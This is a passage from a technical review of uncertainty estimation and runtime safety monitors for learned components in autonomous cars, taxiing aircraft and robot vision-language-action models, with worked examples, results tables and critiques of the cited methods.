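With 5 losses of control in 20 runs, the estimated success rate is 0.73. To combine $m$ signals, the method multiplies their separate success rates and divides by the overall success rate $P(b)$ raised to the power $m-1$. This avoids simulating every combination of faults, but it assumes that the signals are independent both overall and among the cases in which the barrier works. The formula can also give probabilities above 1, which are impossible. If the overall success rate is 0.8 and two favourable signals each correspond to 0.95, it gives 0.95² / 0.8 = 1.13.

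Hartsell and colleagues also assume that the barriers share no failure modes. Including the weather in the state $s$ relaxes this assumption, since rain can lower the success rates of both the cameras and the radar brake, but this helps only when the state is known. When the state is uncertain, their printed formula averages the rate of losing control across all possible states, does the same for the failure rate of the emergency brake, and multiplies the two averages. With the failure rates from the fog example, this gives a 1% chance that both barriers fail. Multiplying the two rates for each state before averaging gives the correct figure of 3.25%.

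In about 600 simulated drives, Hartsell and colleagues found a strong correlation between ReSonAte's risk estimates and actual collisions. Each estimate took 0.3 milliseconds on average, not counting the monitors. The correlation supports using ReSonAte to rank situations by risk, but it doesn't show that the estimated rates are accurate, since it would be the same if every estimate were ten times too high. The validation scenes may also overlap with those used to estimate the success rates. Hartsell and colleagues estimated those rates from a few of 46 generated scenes, and they describe the validation set as 46 scenes from the same generator. Ruchkin and colleagues regard ReSonAte as similar to their own Bayesian composition.

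### Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic

Like evidential networks, Dempster-Shafer theory distinguishes balanced evidence from a lack of evidence. It does so by letting a source assign part of its belief to "unknown". To combine two sources, Dempster's rule multiplies their beliefs, discards the contradictory combinations, and rescales the rest:

$$m(A) = \frac{1}{1-K}\sum_{B\cap C=A} m_1(B)\,m_2(C), \qquad K = \sum_{B\cap C=\emptyset} m_1(B)\,m_2(C).$$

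Suppose a camera assigns 0.6 to "obstacle" and 0.4 to "unknown", while a radar assigns 0.5 to "obstacle", 0.2 to "clear" and 0.3 to "unknown". The belief in an obstacle before rescaling is

$$0.6\times 0.5 + 0.6\times 0.3 + 0.4\times 0.5 = 0.68.$$

"Clear" gets 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08 and "unknown" gets 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12. The conflict $K$ is 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. Dividing by $1 - K$ = 0.88 gives 0.77 for "obstacle", 0.09 for "clear" and 0.14 for "unknown".

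The rule can fail badly when sources conflict, as Lotfi Zadeh pointed out. Suppose the camera assigns 0.99 to "pedestrian" and 0.01 to "cyclist", while the lidar assigns 0.99 to "car" and 0.01 to "cyclist". Only "cyclist" has some belief from both sensors, so after rescaling the rule gives it a belief of 1, although each sensor gave it only 0.01. If each sensor instead moves 0.1 from its most likely class to "unknown", the result is 0.47 for "pedestrian", 0.47 for "car" and only 0.01 for "cyclist". Engineers can therefore avoid the worst failures by always leaving some of each sensor's belief on "unknown", and by checking $K$ before they use the result.

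Subjective logic builds on similar ideas. It describes an opinion by belief $b$, disbelief $d$ and uncertainty $u$, which add up to 1, together with a base rate $a$ that applies when there is no evidence. *Enhanced Position Verification for VANETs using Subjective Logic* (2017) uses it to combine several detectors' opinions on messages between vehicles. With $r$ observations for a claim and $s$ against it, the usual values are

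$$b = \frac{r}{r+s+2}, \qquad d = \frac{s}{r+s+2}, \qquad u = \frac{2}{r+s+2}.$$

The resulting probability is $b + au$. The formula for the uncertainty $u$ is the same as in a two-class evidential network, except that it uses observations instead of the network's learned evidence.

Cumulative fusion, the standard way to combine independent opinions on the same claim, is equivalent to adding up their observations. Suppose one source has 8 observations for the claim and none against, and another has 8 against and none for. Each has an uncertainty of 0.2. Fusion gives 8 observations on each side and lowers the uncertainty to 0.11, even though the sources disagree. *Self-Assessment of Evidential Grid Map Fusion for Robust Motion Planning* (2024) describes this problem. One remedy is to report the conflict separately, using the "degree of conflict" described in *Kalman Filter Meets Subjective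 Logic* (2020). A common formula multiplies the difference between the two sources' probabilities by $1-u$ for each source. Here, with base rates of 0.5, it gives (0.9 − 0.1) × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.51.

Components that share a cause of error create a different problem. If two networks examine the same foggy image and each has 8 observations in favour, cumulative fusion counts 16, although the second 8 may add almost nothing. Average fusion, one of the alternatives in *A Subjective-Logic-based Reliability Estimation Mechanism for Cooperative Information* (2019), would leave the uncertainty at 0.2. Engineers still have to decide which rule fits, because the opinions contain no information about whether their evidence overlaps.

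Recent work applies subjective logic to safety arguments, which link claims about a system to the evidence for them. *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* (2026) distinguishes arguments that need every supporting claim, arguments that need only one, and arguments that combine several pieces of evidence for the same claim. Fusion suits only the last kind. *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) uses the same logic to update confidence while the system is running.

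### Uncertainty wrappers

Kläs and Sembach proposed uncertainty wrappers in 2019. A wrapper is a separate model that estimates the probability that a learned component's output is wrong, without changing the component. *A Study on Mitigating Hard Boundaries of Decision-Tree-based Uncertainty Estimates* (2022) describes a wrapper as combining estimates from two models. The quality impact model estimates how conditions such as rain or darkness affect the error rate, typically with a decision tree that sorts inputs into groups. The scope compliance model estimates whether the component is operating where its designers intended.

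The wrapper gives an upper limit on the error rate at a chosen level of confidence. Suppose one group contains 300 independent test images and the component got them all right. The 95% limit $u$ satisfies $(1-u)^{300} = 0.05$, which gives 1.0%. With only 30 images and no errors, the limit rises to 9.5% because there is less evidence.

If the scope model estimates a 4% chance that the car is outside its intended conditions, a cautious engineer can count every output there as wrong. The combined uncertainty is then

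$$1-(1-0.01)(1-0.04) = 5.0\%.$$

A decision tree has sharp boundaries, so a tiny change in the rain reading can move an image to another group and change its uncertainty abruptly. The 2022 study looked for ways to soften these boundaries. It also cites a 2021 comparison in which Jöckel and Kläs found wrappers especially useful compared with deep ensembles when conditions were less than ideal, for example when training data was limited. A wrapper still depends on its designers choosing the right quality factors. If nobody included glare, the tree would put images with and without glare in the same group.

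*Timeseries-aware Uncertainty Wrappers for Uncertainty Quantification of Information-Fusion-Enhanced AI Models* (2023) extends the method to outputs that combine several readings over time. It also measures how much of the miscalibration comes from overconfidence.

### Giving unreliable sensors less weight

A car can also use uncertainty to improve the estimate itself. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *CRUISE*, combine features from cameras, lidar and radar and give less weight to sensors that seem unreliable. The software compares each part of a sensor's features with stored features from training. AnomalyGPT, a model that processes images and text and was originally designed to find industrial defects, refines the result into a map of unreliable areas. The software suppresses these areas and then gives sensor $m$ the weight

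$$w_m = \frac{e^{-\nu Q_m}+\gamma V}{\sum_k \big(e^{-\nu Q_k}+\gamma V\big)},$$

where $Q_m$ is the sensor's uncertainty from 0 to 1 and $V$ is the variance of the sensors' uncertainties. Wang and colleagues set $\nu = 1$ and $\gamma = 0.5$.

If the uncertainties are 0.9 for the camera, 0.2 for the lidar and 0.3 for the radar, the weights are 0.22, 0.41 and 0.37. These settings limit how far the formula can reduce a sensor's influence. Even if the camera's uncertainty is 1 and the other two are 0, the camera keeps a weight of 0.18, although the earlier step may already have suppressed much of its image. The variance term adds the same amount to every sensor, which makes the weights more equal. It contains no information about whether the sensors' errors coincide, although Wang and colleagues present it as a way to capture dependence between sensors.

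They tested the method on the aiMotive driving dataset with simulated sensor faults. The table gives average precision, which is higher when a detector finds more objects with fewer false reports. The all-point version uses the whole curve of precision against the share of objects found, while the 11-point version samples the curve at 11 points. "Best rival" is the highest score among four other uncertainty methods.

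| Simulated fault | CRUISE, all-point | Best rival, all-point | CRUISE, 11-point | Best rival, 11-point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion blur | 66.0 | 62.6 | 64.8 | 62.6 |
| Over-exposure | 65.6 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 64.9 |
| Under-exposure | 66.0 | 63.3 | 64.8 | 63.5 |
| Lidar noise | 66.0 | 65.5 | 64.6 | 65.1 |

CRUISE clearly leads under blur and under-exposure. For over-exposure and lidar noise, the best method depends on how one calculates the score. On the ordinary aiMotive data, CRUISE had the highest average of the fusion methods tested, but other methods did slightly better on highways and in rain. CRUISE scored 44.2 in rain and 76.3 on highways, so most of the difficulty of rain remained after fusion.

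Processing each frame took 0.64 to 0.70 seconds on one graphics card, about as long as Monte Carlo dropout took for the Cityscapes photographs. Faster hardware could reduce the delay.

The sensor weights measure how much each sensor contributes relative to the others, not how reliable the fused result is. They always add up to 1, so three sensors that each have an uncertainty of 0.1 get a weight of one third each, and the weights stay the same if fog and spray raise all three uncertainties to 0.9. A planner that received only the fused detections and these weights couldn't distinguish the two situations. It would need a separate confidence, calibrated on the fused output, to decide whether to slow down.

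## Does component confidence predict whether the system is safe?

A car travelling at 25 metres per second needs about 57 metres to stop, covering 12.5 metres during a half-second delay and 44.6 metres while braking at 7 metres per second squared. Suppose its camera network estimates that a parked car is 150 metres away, with a standard deviation of 20 metres, and the true distance is 130 metres. The error is large but harmless, because the car has 73 metres to spare.

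Now suppose the network places a stopped car at 60 metres, with a standard deviation of 0.5 metres. The planner brakes fully at once, which would stop the vehicle 3 metres short if the estimate were correct. If the true distance is 54 metres, the vehicle hits the stopped car at 24 km/h. A monitor that raised an alarm whenever the standard deviation exceeded 5 metres would have stopped the vehicle in the first case but raised no alarm in the second.

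A more useful number is the probability that the true distance is shorter than the stopping distance. If the errors are normally distributed, this is about two in a million for the parked car, which is too low to trigger a needless alarm. For the stopped car, the reported standard deviation gives about six in a billion, but an accurate one of 6 metres would give 32%. Relating uncertainty to the task therefore prevents needless alarms about large, harmless errors, but it can't reveal an error when the network is confident.

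### The same confidence in different systems

Deglurkar, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *System-Level Analysis of Module Uncertainty Quantification in the Autonomy Pipeline*, measured how much the rest of the system matters. Let $C$ be the cost of the vehicle's final decision, $c$ the highest acceptable cost, $z$ the type of situation, and $l$ a description of the component's error and stated uncertainty. Then

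$$P(C>c) = \sum_z P(z)\sum_l P(l\mid z)\,P(C>c\mid l,z).$$

The last factor describes how the planner and controller respond to each combination of error and uncertainty. Engineers estimate this factor from data, set a limit on the total, and work out how often the component can be wrong in each situation without exceeding that limit.

Suppose another vehicle is close by in 20% of situations. In those situations, the planner makes a bad decision 2% of the time if the component is accurate and 30% if it is inaccurate. When the other vehicle is far away, these figures are 0.5% and 1%. To keep bad decisions below 3% overall, the component can be inaccurate in up to 39% of close situations if it is always accurate when the vehicle is far away. If it is always inaccurate when the vehicle is far away, the limit for close situations falls only to 32%.

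One of their two test systems warns pilots about vehicles on the runway before landing. A neural network finds possible vehicles in camera images and gives each a confidence. A tracker combines the detections over time to decide whether a vehicle is there. The simplest tracker that uses confidence converts each value $m$ into odds, $m/(1-m)$, and multiplies the odds from successive images. Three detections at 0.9 give odds of 729 to 1. If only 70% of such detections are correct, the odds should be about 13 to 1, even assuming independent errors.

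Two other trackers use the average and variance of recent confidences and learn from earlier data how these relate to real vehicles. In 12 recorded landing scenarios, poor calibration harmed the simplest tracker most. A tracker can make up for some of the detector's miscalibration, so the detector's calibration error alone doesn't determine how well the system works.

Deglurkar and colleagues also brightened or darkened the images and estimated the share of brightness changes at which each tracker stayed within set limits for misses (0.45) and false detections (0.11).

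| Tracker | Miss rate, normal images | False detection rate, normal images | Changes tolerated, misses | Changes tolerated, false detections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignores confidence | 0.217 | 0.048 | 93% | 80% |
| Multiplies the odds | 0.286 | 0.032 | 22% | 0% |
| Regression on recent confidences | 0.227 | 0.075 | 77% | 56% |
| Histogram of recent confidences | 0.204 | 0.079 | 82% | 17% |

Using confidence brought little benefit. The histogram tracker missed slightly fewer vehicles than the one that ignored confidence, but it produced more false detections and tolerated fewer changes in brightness. With only 12 scenarios, the difference in misses may be due to chance. The 0% in the table is misleading, because that tracker met the limit easily on normal images. Its fitted curve was probably too uncertain to satisfy the study's requirement of 90% probability.

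The other system was a driving program, tested on 12,452 real traffic situations from nuScenes. One component predicts where the nearest road user will go, and the planner responds to uncertainty by either keeping further away or staying closer to the centre of its lane. Keeping away gave the best clearance, on average 2.6 centimetres more than a planner with perfect predictions, if the paper's distances are in metres. Lane-keeping left about 8 centimetres less. On a broader measure of driving quality, lane-keeping did better than the planner that ignored uncertainty, and keeping away did worse.

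The poor clearance under lane-keeping may come from the formula rather than the idea behind it. If $\sigma$ is the uncertainty from 0 to 1, the planner multiplies the penalty for collisions by $\sigma$ and the penalty for leaving the lane's centre by $1/(1-\sigma)$. Collisions therefore carry no penalty when there is no uncertainty. The ratio of the lane-centre weight to the collision weight is $1/\big(\sigma(1-\sigma)\big)$, which is lowest at an uncertainty of 0.5, where it is 4, and rises to about 11 at both 0.1 and 0.9. This explains why Deglurkar and colleagues found that the planner worked best at about 0.5.

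Average clearance is also a weak measure of danger. They count a plan as bad if it loses more than 2 centimetres of clearance compared with perfect prediction, whether 1 metre or 50 metres remain. Because they evaluated each decision separately, the tests don't show whether the car would have corrected a bad plan a moment later.

### Forecasting the violation itself

A monitor can ignore the component's confidence and predict whether the vehicle is about to break a safety rule. The composed monitors for the underwater vehicle did this by checking whether the assumptions of a safety proof held. In *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*, Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) instead trained networks to forecast the vehicle's distance from the safety limit.

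Sharifi and colleagues' main example is another aircraft that taxis by camera in the X-Plane simulator. The aircraft must stay within 5 metres of the centre line and within 5 degrees of its direction. Every second, the monitor receives the camera network's recent outputs, the aircraft's actual recent deviation, and details such as the time of day and cloud cover. It forecasts the next three seconds, which they take as the minimum time a person needs to react.

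The forecast is a range of possible values, so engineers can choose how cautious to be. An alarm based on the median sounds if the middle forecast breaks the limit. An alarm based on the 99.5% forecast sounds unless the network puts the probability of staying within the limit above 99.5%. In 1,996 simulated scenarios, the best of four forecasting networks gave these results:

| Rule and forecast used | Violations caught | Alarms correct |
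|---|---|---|
| Distance, median | 98.5% | 99.3% |
| Distance, 99.5% | 100.0% | 92.4% |
| Heading, median | 61.8% | 80.4% |
| Heading, 99.5% | 93.2% | 30.8% |

The results for distance are less impressive than they look. In many scenarios, the camera network followed an imaginary line more than 5 metres from the real one, so the aircraft stayed outside the limit for a long time. The published figures imply roughly 49,000 three-second windows with a violation, or about 47 for each scenario that had any. A monitor that knows the aircraft's actual position can easily predict that an aircraft already outside the limit will still be outside a few seconds later. Predicting the first crossing is harder and more useful, but Sharifi and colleagues don't report those results separately.

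They also trained the monitor on the earlier part of each scenario and tested it on the end. The test therefore shows how well the monitor tracks a scenario it was partly trained on, which is easier than predicting what happens on an unfamiliar runway.

Lin, Dutta and colleagues (2025) point out in *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* that unfamiliar inputs often do no harm, as with the painted lines that caused no crash. They trained a small network to balance a pole on a moving cart, then changed gravity and the pole's length and mass. In many settings, the cart moved very differently than it had in training, but the network still kept the pole upright.

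Lin and colleagues' monitor predicts a vehicle's next five positions, finds the smallest distance to an obstacle, and subtracts the minimum safe distance to get a margin. Suppose a small car must stay 0.3 metres from the walls and the monitor predicts that it will come within 0.4 metres, leaving a margin of 0.1 metres. If recent predictions often overestimated the distance by up to 0.15 metres, the monitor raises an alarm. Adaptive conformal prediction sets this allowance for error and increases it when errors exceed it. Lin and colleagues also saved sequences with large errors and used them to train additional predictors.

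They tested the monitor on a simulated car with lidar in a corridor and on a simulated race car among other vehicles. Each cell shows the share of violations caught, followed by the share of alarms that were correct.

| Change from training | Prediction alone | With allowance | With allowance and further training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corridor, 5 of 21 lidar rays missing | 48%, 100% | 56%, 92% | 94%, 76% |
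| Corridor, strong lidar noise | 79%, 97% | 96%, 61% | 98%, 79% |
| Race, up to five other vehicles instead of one | 82%, 71% | 97%, 54% | 98%, 59% |

The conformal allowance had little effect when lidar rays were missing, although its coverage stayed within the theoretical limits. Those limits hold only on average over time, so the predictions can still fail just before a crash. Further training helped much more, but it requires examples from the changed conditions, so it can't protect a car the first time those conditions occur.

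Lin and colleagues assume that the monitor receives the vehicle's exact state and the obstacles' exact positions. The missing lidar rays therefore impaired the controller but not the monitor. On a real car, the monitor might get the car's position from the same damaged lidar, so the alarms and the steering could fail at the same time.

### Uncertainty that would change the plan

A car can also ask whether resolving an uncertainty would change what it does. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Matters*, use this idea to decide when a car should consult a larger model on a remote server. The car first plans a cautious route at cost $J_{\text{base}}$. It then simulates other possible positions of the obstacles, written $\xi$, and computes the cost $J(\xi)$ of the best plan for each. The expected planning gain is

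$$\mathrm{EPG} = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{J_{\text{base}}-J(\xi)}{J_{\text{base}}}\right].$$

Suppose the cautious plan has a penalty of 100. If there is an even chance that the obstacle leaves enough room for a plan with a penalty of 70, and otherwise nothing changes, asking about the obstacle lowers the expected penalty by 15%, a gain of 0.15. Asking about an uncertain object far from the route gives a gain of zero. The car sends a request only if the gain outweighs the cost and delay of asking and the answer is expected to arrive before the car reaches the obstacle.

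Chen and colleagues tested this in CARLA on a route of about 110 metres with seven vehicles and four objects of unfamiliar types. The car took 25.94 seconds with no requests to the server, 24.09 seconds with a request every five seconds (four in total), and 22.35 seconds with their method, which made two requests. When obstacles moved, they report a success rate more than 6% higher than with regular requests. The times come from a single static route, so they can't establish how often the method helps.

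The formula makes a request more likely when the possible news is good than when it is bad. Suppose the obstacle may stand further into the lane than the car assumed, in which case the best safe plan has a cost of 130. This possibility contributes a gain of −0.3, which makes a request less likely even though an answer could prevent a collision. A standard value-of-information calculation would compare the current plan with the best plan in each possible situation, so its result could never be negative.

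The car avoids some of these cases by enlarging the obstacles in its cautious plan. But an object the detector never reports doesn't appear in any of the simulated situations, so it can't trigger a request. The detector's confidence check also flagged only 61% of detections of unfamiliar types in the test data. This method can prevent needless requests, but it depends on the detector picking up the object in the first place.

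### What should the vehicle do?

Slowing down is often the mildest response. If the car from the start of this section drives at 15 metres per second instead of 25, its stopping distance falls from 57 to 24 metres. An error of 6 metres at 60 metres then no longer causes a crash, even though the distance estimate hasn't improved. Switching to another sensor or controller lets the vehicle continue, provided the replacement doesn't share the fault. A driver can take over if the alarm comes early enough, but at 25 metres per second the car travels 75 metres in three seconds. Stopping suits a taxiing aircraft better than a car in a fast lane, and it isn't possible for an aircraft in flight.

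*Run-Time Assurance for Learning-Enabled Systems* (Cofer, Amundson and colleagues, 2020) describes the architecture of an aircraft taxiing design from Collins Aerospace that combines several of these responses. A neural network uses camera images to guide the aircraft, while several monitors with different sources of information check whether it remains safe. The system selects among the monitors and slows the aircraft when uncertainty is too high, so that the uncertainty can fall as more measurements arrive.

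Slowing the aircraft gives the monitors more time for each metre of runway. If they need two seconds to settle on a reliable position and the aircraft points 5 degrees away from the centre line, it drifts 1.7 metres sideways in that time at 10 metres per second, compared with 0.35 metres at 2 metres per second. Slowing down helps when the noise averages out over time. If mud covers the camera, more images won't help, and the aircraft needs another sensor or has to stop.

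The design follows ASTM F3269, as did the NASA and Boeing system that checked for dirt on the lens. Cofer and colleagues showed that the design could keep the aircraft safe despite defects in the neural network, but they didn't give a failure rate for service on real runways.

The student racing car of Manchingal and colleagues connects uncertainty to speed more directly, by slowing as the entropy of its direction estimate rises. However, entropy does not show which directions the network considers likely. It is 1 bit whether the network assigns equal probability to "left-medium" and "left-hard" or to "left-hard" and "right-hard". A steering angle between the two may work well enough in the first case, but in the second it would send the car straight into the cones.

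A speed rule for this car could instead use the expected distance from the correct path. If confusing two neighbouring directions moves the car 0.3 metres off its path and confusing hard left with hard right moves it 4 metres, the rule would set very different speeds for the two cases, even at the same entropy. Engineers would need to measure these distances on the track, and the distances would change with speed and grip.

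### Where to set the alarm

A threshold follows from the cost of each mistake. Let $p$ be the probability of a safety violation, $C_M$ the cost of missing it and $C_F$ the cost of a false alarm. If an alarm prevents the violation, it is worth raising when $p\,C_M > (1-p)\,C_F$, which means

$$p > \frac{C_F}{C_F+C_M}.$$

If a missed violation is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold for raising an alarm is a violation probability of 1/21, or 4.8%. If it is 1,000 times as bad, the threshold is 0.1%.

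With several possible responses, the same comparison gives several thresholds. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 units. Slowing down costs 1 unit and prevents 70% of collisions, while stopping costs 10 and prevents 95%. The expected costs are then

$$\text{continue: } 1000p, \qquad \text{slow: } 1+300p, \qquad \text{stop: } 10+50p.$$

The car should slow down when $p$ exceeds 0.14% and stop when it exceeds 3.6%. If stopping in traffic adds a 1% risk of being hit from behind, the expected loss from stopping increases by 10 units and the stopping threshold rises to 7.6%.

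These thresholds require very precise calibration. A car that slows down at 0.14% has to distinguish a confidence in safety of 0.999 from one of 0.998. The usual ten-bin calibration test groups both with every other confidence above 0.9, so a low average calibration error doesn't show that the monitor is accurate near the threshold.

Engineers can also choose a threshold from recorded mistakes, without treating the score as a probability. Sharifi and colleagues counted these for the taxiing aircraft, averaged over 30 training runs:

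| Forecast used for the alarm | Distance, missed | Distance, false alarms | Heading, missed | Heading, false alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median | 729 | 348 | 867 | 345 |
| 95% | 131 | 1,677 | 420 | 1,753 |
| 97.5% | 78 | 2,190 | 326 | 2,386 |
| 99.5% | 17 | 4,026 | 154 | 4,809 |

Moving from the 97.5% to the 99.5% forecast adds about 30 false alarms for each extra violation caught for distance, and about 14 for heading. If a missed violation is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the best of these settings is 97.5% for distance and 99.5% for heading.

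At that setting, only 31% of the heading alarms are correct, compared with 92% of the distance alarms, even though the numbers of false alarms are similar. The shares differ mainly because distance violations were about 20 times as common in the simulations. The share of correct alarms affects whether people keep trusting the monitor, but it is a poor guide to the value of catching one more violation.

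Sharifi and colleagues ranked the forecasters by F3, a score that weights each missed violation about as heavily as nine false alarms. That ratio is appropriate if the delay from a false alarm is one-ninth as bad as leaving the safe part of the runway. An airport might well choose a much higher ratio. Engineers would also have to adjust the recorded counts for real operation, where violations should be far rarer, as with the underwater vehicle's simulated fin faults.

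### What standards and regulators ask for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's *Guidance for Level 1 & 2 Machine Learning Applications* (2024) covers systems that assist people or work with them. It asks applicants to design the system so that it can monitor whether its inputs stay within the intended operating conditions, in both range and distribution, and whether its outputs stay within the specified limits of performance and confidence. The system should indicate any deviation to the user.

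This concept paper is non-binding guidance. In November 2025, EASA published NPA 2025-07, a formal proposal with detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation, and accepted comments on it until 10 February 2026. ASTM F3269 covers only the monitor and backup around an unverified function.

For road vehicles, ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that arise when a system performs too poorly for the situation, even though nothing has broken. Manufacturers have to look for conditions that trigger such hazards, including after the car enters service. ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, applies safety engineering to AI components in cars, and its measures include monitoring in operation. It is a "publicly available specification", a provisional document that ISO can later replace with a full standard.

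None of these documents sets a general limit on a monitor's calibration error or its rate of missed alarms. Manufacturers have to derive such limits from their own system's hazards and defend them with evidence, which is why the planner's response and the consequences of each mistake matter.

UN Regulation No. 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane-keeping systems, which drive without constant supervision. These systems must detect conditions that shorten their sensors' range and compensate, for example by slowing down or returning control to the driver. If the driver doesn't respond to a request to take over, the car must normally wait at least 10 seconds before it begins a manoeuvre to stop. At 25 metres per second, it travels 250 metres in that time, so a monitor that forecasts only three seconds ahead would warn too late.

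## Do these methods work when the component is a large pretrained model?

A vision-language-action model, or VLA, is one large network that takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the cup on the plate", and outputs the movements of a robot arm. Developers usually start from a network pretrained on text and images from the internet and then train it on recordings of robots. Several monitors now exist to recognise when these models fail. They work fairly well on the tasks they were trained on, but much less reliably on new ones.

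Sinha, Dixit and colleagues (2026) explain in *Rethinking Safety for Generalist Robots* why the older methods are hard to transfer. Ensembles require too much computation. At two bytes per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes, so five copies take up about 70. Engineers could save training time by starting all five from the same pretrained network, but the copies would share any gaps in what it learned.

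The training data is also rarely available, so a monitor can't compare a new image with it. Even with full access, it is unclear what would count as unfamiliar to a model trained on much of the internet. For example, a robot may never have handled a certain bottle that appears in thousands of the pretraining photographs.

A VLA also combines perception, planning and control, which engineers used to separate. The braking car's network produced a distance in metres, which a monitor could compare with a radar reading. A VLA may output only a movement, and many different movements can be correct.

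A robot can still succeed at a new task. *SAFE* (Gu, Ju and colleagues, 2025) reports that vision-language-action models succeed in 80–90% of attempts at familiar tasks and 30–60% at new ones. A monitor that stopped the robot whenever the task was new would prevent all of the successes at new tasks.

### Uncertainty in the actions

Some VLAs, such as OpenVLA and $\pi_0$-FAST, produce each action as a series of tokens, as a language model does, and assign each token a probability. These probabilities are the closest equivalent of a classifier's softmax scores, but they predict failure poorly. Gu and colleagues tested four scores based on them, and the best AUROC on new tasks was 0.62 in simulation and 0.54 on a real robot.

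Another approach is to run the model several times on the same input and measure how much the actions differ. If five sampled actions move the gripper 10 centimetres to the left of a cup and five move it 10 centimetres to the right, the variance is 100 square centimetres. But both routes may be safe, so a large variance doesn't always indicate trouble.

STAC (Agia et al., 2024) avoids this problem by comparing plans over time. Many robot policies plan a "chunk" of future actions, execute the first few, and then plan again, so consecutive chunks overlap. STAC samples many chunks at each step and scores how much the distribution of the overlapping actions differs from the one at the previous step. If half the samples go left and half go right both times, the distributions match and the score stays low, but it rises if the robot keeps changing its plan.

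Drawing multiple samples from a model takes time. Xu, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?*, measured 1.45 seconds per step for STAC with 256 samples, which was too slow for their real robots. Gu and colleagues found that drawing only ten samples instead of one made $\pi_0$ take 1.52 times as long and $\pi_0$-FAST 2.21 times as long.

A faster version takes one chunk $a_t^1, a_t^2, \dots$ per step. If the robot executes $K$ actions before it plans again, the inconsistency over $M$ overlapping actions is

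$$c_t = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{j=1}^{M}\big\lVert a_{t-1}^{K+j} - a_t^{\,j}\big\rVert.$$

Whether inconsistency predicts failure depends on how the model tends to fail. On new simulated tasks, the full version of STAC had an AUROC of 0.85 for $\pi_0$-FAST but 0.48 for $\pi_0$. *FailureSpot* (Ma, Liu and Zhu, 2026) offers a likely explanation. When $\pi_0$-FAST fails, it often swings the arm about, which makes its plans inconsistent. $\pi_0$ often repeats the same unsuccessful grasp, and OpenVLA often stops moving. A robot that repeats the same mistake can have consistent plans, just as the members of an ensemble can all predict the same wrong distance.

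### Learning from successful runs only

Robots can fail in too many ways for engineers to collect examples of them all. Xu and colleagues therefore trained their detector, FAIL-Detect, only on successful runs. A small network scores each moment of a run, and the detector raises an alarm when the score exceeds a conformal threshold.

Their best score uses a normalising flow trained on observations from successful runs. The flow maps each new observation to a noise vector $z$, and the score is $\lVert z\rVert^2$. Familiar observations should map to typical noise vectors, so a longer vector suggests that the observation is unfamiliar. The alarm goes off only when the score is high, so it would miss an unfamiliar observation that the flow mapped close to zero.

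The threshold changes during the run because some moments, such as a grasp, normally produce higher scores than others. Let $\mu_t$ be the average score at time $t$ in successful runs and $\sigma_t$ its usual spread. One way to set the threshold is as follows:

1. For each successful calibration run, find the largest value of $(s_t-\mu_t)/\sigma_t$ at any time.
2. Take the conformal quantile $\hat q$ of these values, with one value per run.
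3. Raise an alarm when the score exceeds $\mu_t + \hat q\,\sigma_t$.

With 20 calibration runs and a 10% error rate, $\hat q$ is the 19th smallest value. Suppose it is 2.5. If the average score is 10 with a spread of 2 while the arm reaches for a cup, the threshold is 15. If the average is 20 with a spread of 6 during the grasp, the threshold is 35. A score of 25 would trigger an alarm during the reach but not during the grasp.

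Counting each run as one example avoids treating near-identical neighbouring frames as separate examples. For a new successful run under the same conditions, the chance of any false alarm is at most 10%, provided $\mu_t$ and $\sigma_t$ come from separate runs. The method sets no similar limit on missed failures, because the calibration data contains no failures. *Robot-WATCHDOG* (2026), which represents the scene as a graph of objects, uses a similar threshold but omits the usual correction for a small calibration set, and describes its error level as approximate. With 20 runs, omitting the correction would mean using the 18th smallest value as the threshold, and the false alarm rate could reach 14%.

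Xu and colleagues tested FAIL-Detect on four simulated tasks and on two tasks with a real two-armed robot, folding a towel and cleaning up a spill. They used smaller policies trained for one task each, not VLAs. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of failures caught and the share of successes not flagged, was about 76% in simulation and 74% on the real robot. These figures are somewhat optimistic because they average the results of whichever score did best in each setting, which nobody would know in advance. The real-robot tests also had only 50 runs. If half of them failed, the margin of error on 74% would be about 12 percentage points.

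The flow score took at most 0.04 seconds per step and usually raised the alarm before a successful run would have ended. In nearly all the simulated tests, STAC raised the alarm only after that point, too late to be very useful.

New conditions caused many false alarms on the real robot. Xu and colleagues crumpled the towel and put an unfamiliar spatula beside it, or replaced the usual white or grey cleaning towel with a green one. With thresholds calibrated under the original conditions, most scores they tried became less accurate, and in some cases nearly every successful run triggered an alarm. Recalibrating on successful runs from the new setting helped, but a robot that has just entered a new setting has no such runs. Xu and colleagues note that many successful runs were slow or jerky, so some alarms may have been reasonable.

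### Detectors inside the model

Gu and colleagues trained their detector, SAFE, on both successful and failed runs from several tasks. At each step, it takes the features $e_t$ from the VLA's last layer. A small network $g$ turns them into a number, the function $\sigma$ squeezes this number to between 0 and 1, and the detector adds up the results:

$$s_t = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t}\sigma\big(g(e_\tau)\big).$$

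Training raises this score in failed runs and lowers it in successful ones. The VLA already computes the features, so SAFE adds less than a millisecond per step. Another version of SAFE uses an LSTM, a network that keeps a memory of earlier steps.

In the real-robot experiment, a Franka arm controlled by $\pi_0$-FAST performed 13 tasks, such as closing a drawer, placing a marker in a cup and unfolding a cloth. Gu and colleagues collected 30 successes and 30 failures for each task, 780 runs in all. They left three tasks out of training and repeated the experiment with five different choices of those three. The table gives the AUROC for telling failed runs from successful ones.

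| Score | Simulation, new tasks | Real robot, familiar tasks | Real robot, new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest token entropy | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.54 |
| Consistency of consecutive chunks, one sample | 0.74 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| Flow score | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.52 |
| Nearest neighbours (Euclidean distance) | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| SAFE, LSTM | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.59 |
| SAFE, summed score | 0.78 | 0.87 | 0.64 |

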